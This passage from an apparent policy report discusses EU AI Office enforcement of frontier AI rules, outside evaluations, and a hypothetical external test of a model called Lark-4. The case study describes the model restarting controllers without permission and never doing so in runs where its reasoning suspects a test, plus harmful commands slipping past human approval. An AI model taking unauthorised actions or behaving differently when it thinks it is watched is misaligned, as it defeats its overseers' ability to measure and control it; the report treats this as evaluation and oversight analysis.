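Experts appointed from outside can fill some of these gaps. But the Office still needs its own specialists to write the assignment and recognise a weak result, because without them it would have to trust its contractor much as it now has to trust the provider.

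### Calls for faster enforcement

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations including SaferAI wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules' credibility depended on the Commission imposing penalties in appropriate cases.

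Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She thought cyber risks would be a reasonable place to start, but that the Office should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

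Concentrating on a few providers makes sense when good tests take weeks. But a less prominent company might release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards while officials are busy elsewhere. Officials would reduce that danger by testing many models quickly, then thoroughly testing those with worrying results.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech report from September, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030. This may be the letter Soares describes, although Soares does not mention the figure of 160.

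Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the news agency AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough. He asked for technical staff, political backing and operational independence. Political backing and independence matter because most of the companies concerned are American and the US government opposes strict regulation.

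Access can also depend more directly on the US government. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. If access takes that long, a more capable model may already be on the market by the time a tester finishes the evaluation.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said they had already forced providers to hand over information, but declined to give details. The Commission has good reasons to keep companies' secrets, but it could still publish how many models it has tested, how long it took to get access, and how often its results differed from the providers'. Those figures would help the public judge its work without revealing how to attack a model.

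### Burden, confidentiality and security

Companies can object that outside tests are slow and expensive. Examining the four specified risks one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 16 weeks. But evaluators can work in parallel, and small and mid-sized companies may ask the AI Office for support or resources. The burden is modest compared with the cost of training such a model, though a delay of several weeks can matter in a competitive market.

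Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because evaluators may learn how an unreleased product works and may later work for a competitor. The Code therefore lets companies require evaluators to promise secrecy, but evaluators should still be free to tell the AI Office about a danger. They could also tell the public what they tested, what access they had and whether the model passed, without giving technical details.

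The strongest objection concerns security. Someone could steal any additional copy of a model's parameters, and if a regulator lost its copy of a dangerous model, it would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that deep access can open new routes of attack, and they consider it potentially problematic to run sensitive tests on commercial cloud services.

Testers can avoid most of this danger by working on the provider's own servers. Many checks, including attacks on a filter through ordinary accounts, do not require a copy of the parameters. However, testing on those servers makes it easier for the provider to watch. The Code forbids Signatories to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission, but evaluators may find it hard to tell whether a provider has obeyed. They could run their most important tasks on a separate, secure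 computer and the rest on the provider's servers.

### An outside test of Lark-4

In May 2027, while Larkfield is testing Lark-4's new tool for live networks, it also hires a security firm from Copenhagen. Larkfield first offers the firm two weeks with the filtered model. The firm insists on 20 business days, the version without safeguards, and access to the model's hidden reasoning, and Larkfield agrees.

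The firm begins with the draft report's claim that Larkfield's team got working attack code from the unprotected model in 66 of 120 tasks, or 55%. With better tools and more attempts per task, the firm succeeds in 84, or 70%. Both results fall within Tier 2, which ends at 80%. But the top of the uncertainty range rises from about 64% to about 78%, leaving almost no safety margin below Tier 3. Larkfield adopts the firm's method and starts preparing its Tier 3 safeguards.

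The firm then studies Lark-4's tendency to restart controllers without permission, which occurs in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%. In 100 of the 400 runs, the model's reasoning contains a remark that it may be in a test, and it never restarts a controller. All 12 cases occur in the other 300 runs, a rate of 4%. If awareness of the test made no difference, 100 runs without a restart would be unlikely, so Larkfield uses the 4% figure.

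Finally, the firm examines the correction, the engineers' approval step. The software lets no command through without approval, but when the firm slips 20 harmful commands into a normal working day, the engineers approve 6. Larkfield changes the approval screen to show the expected effect of each command. In a second trial with 20 different harmful commands, the engineers approve only one, but with so few commands the true approval rate could still be as high as about 25%. Larkfield therefore blocks the most dangerous commands completely until it has run a larger trial.
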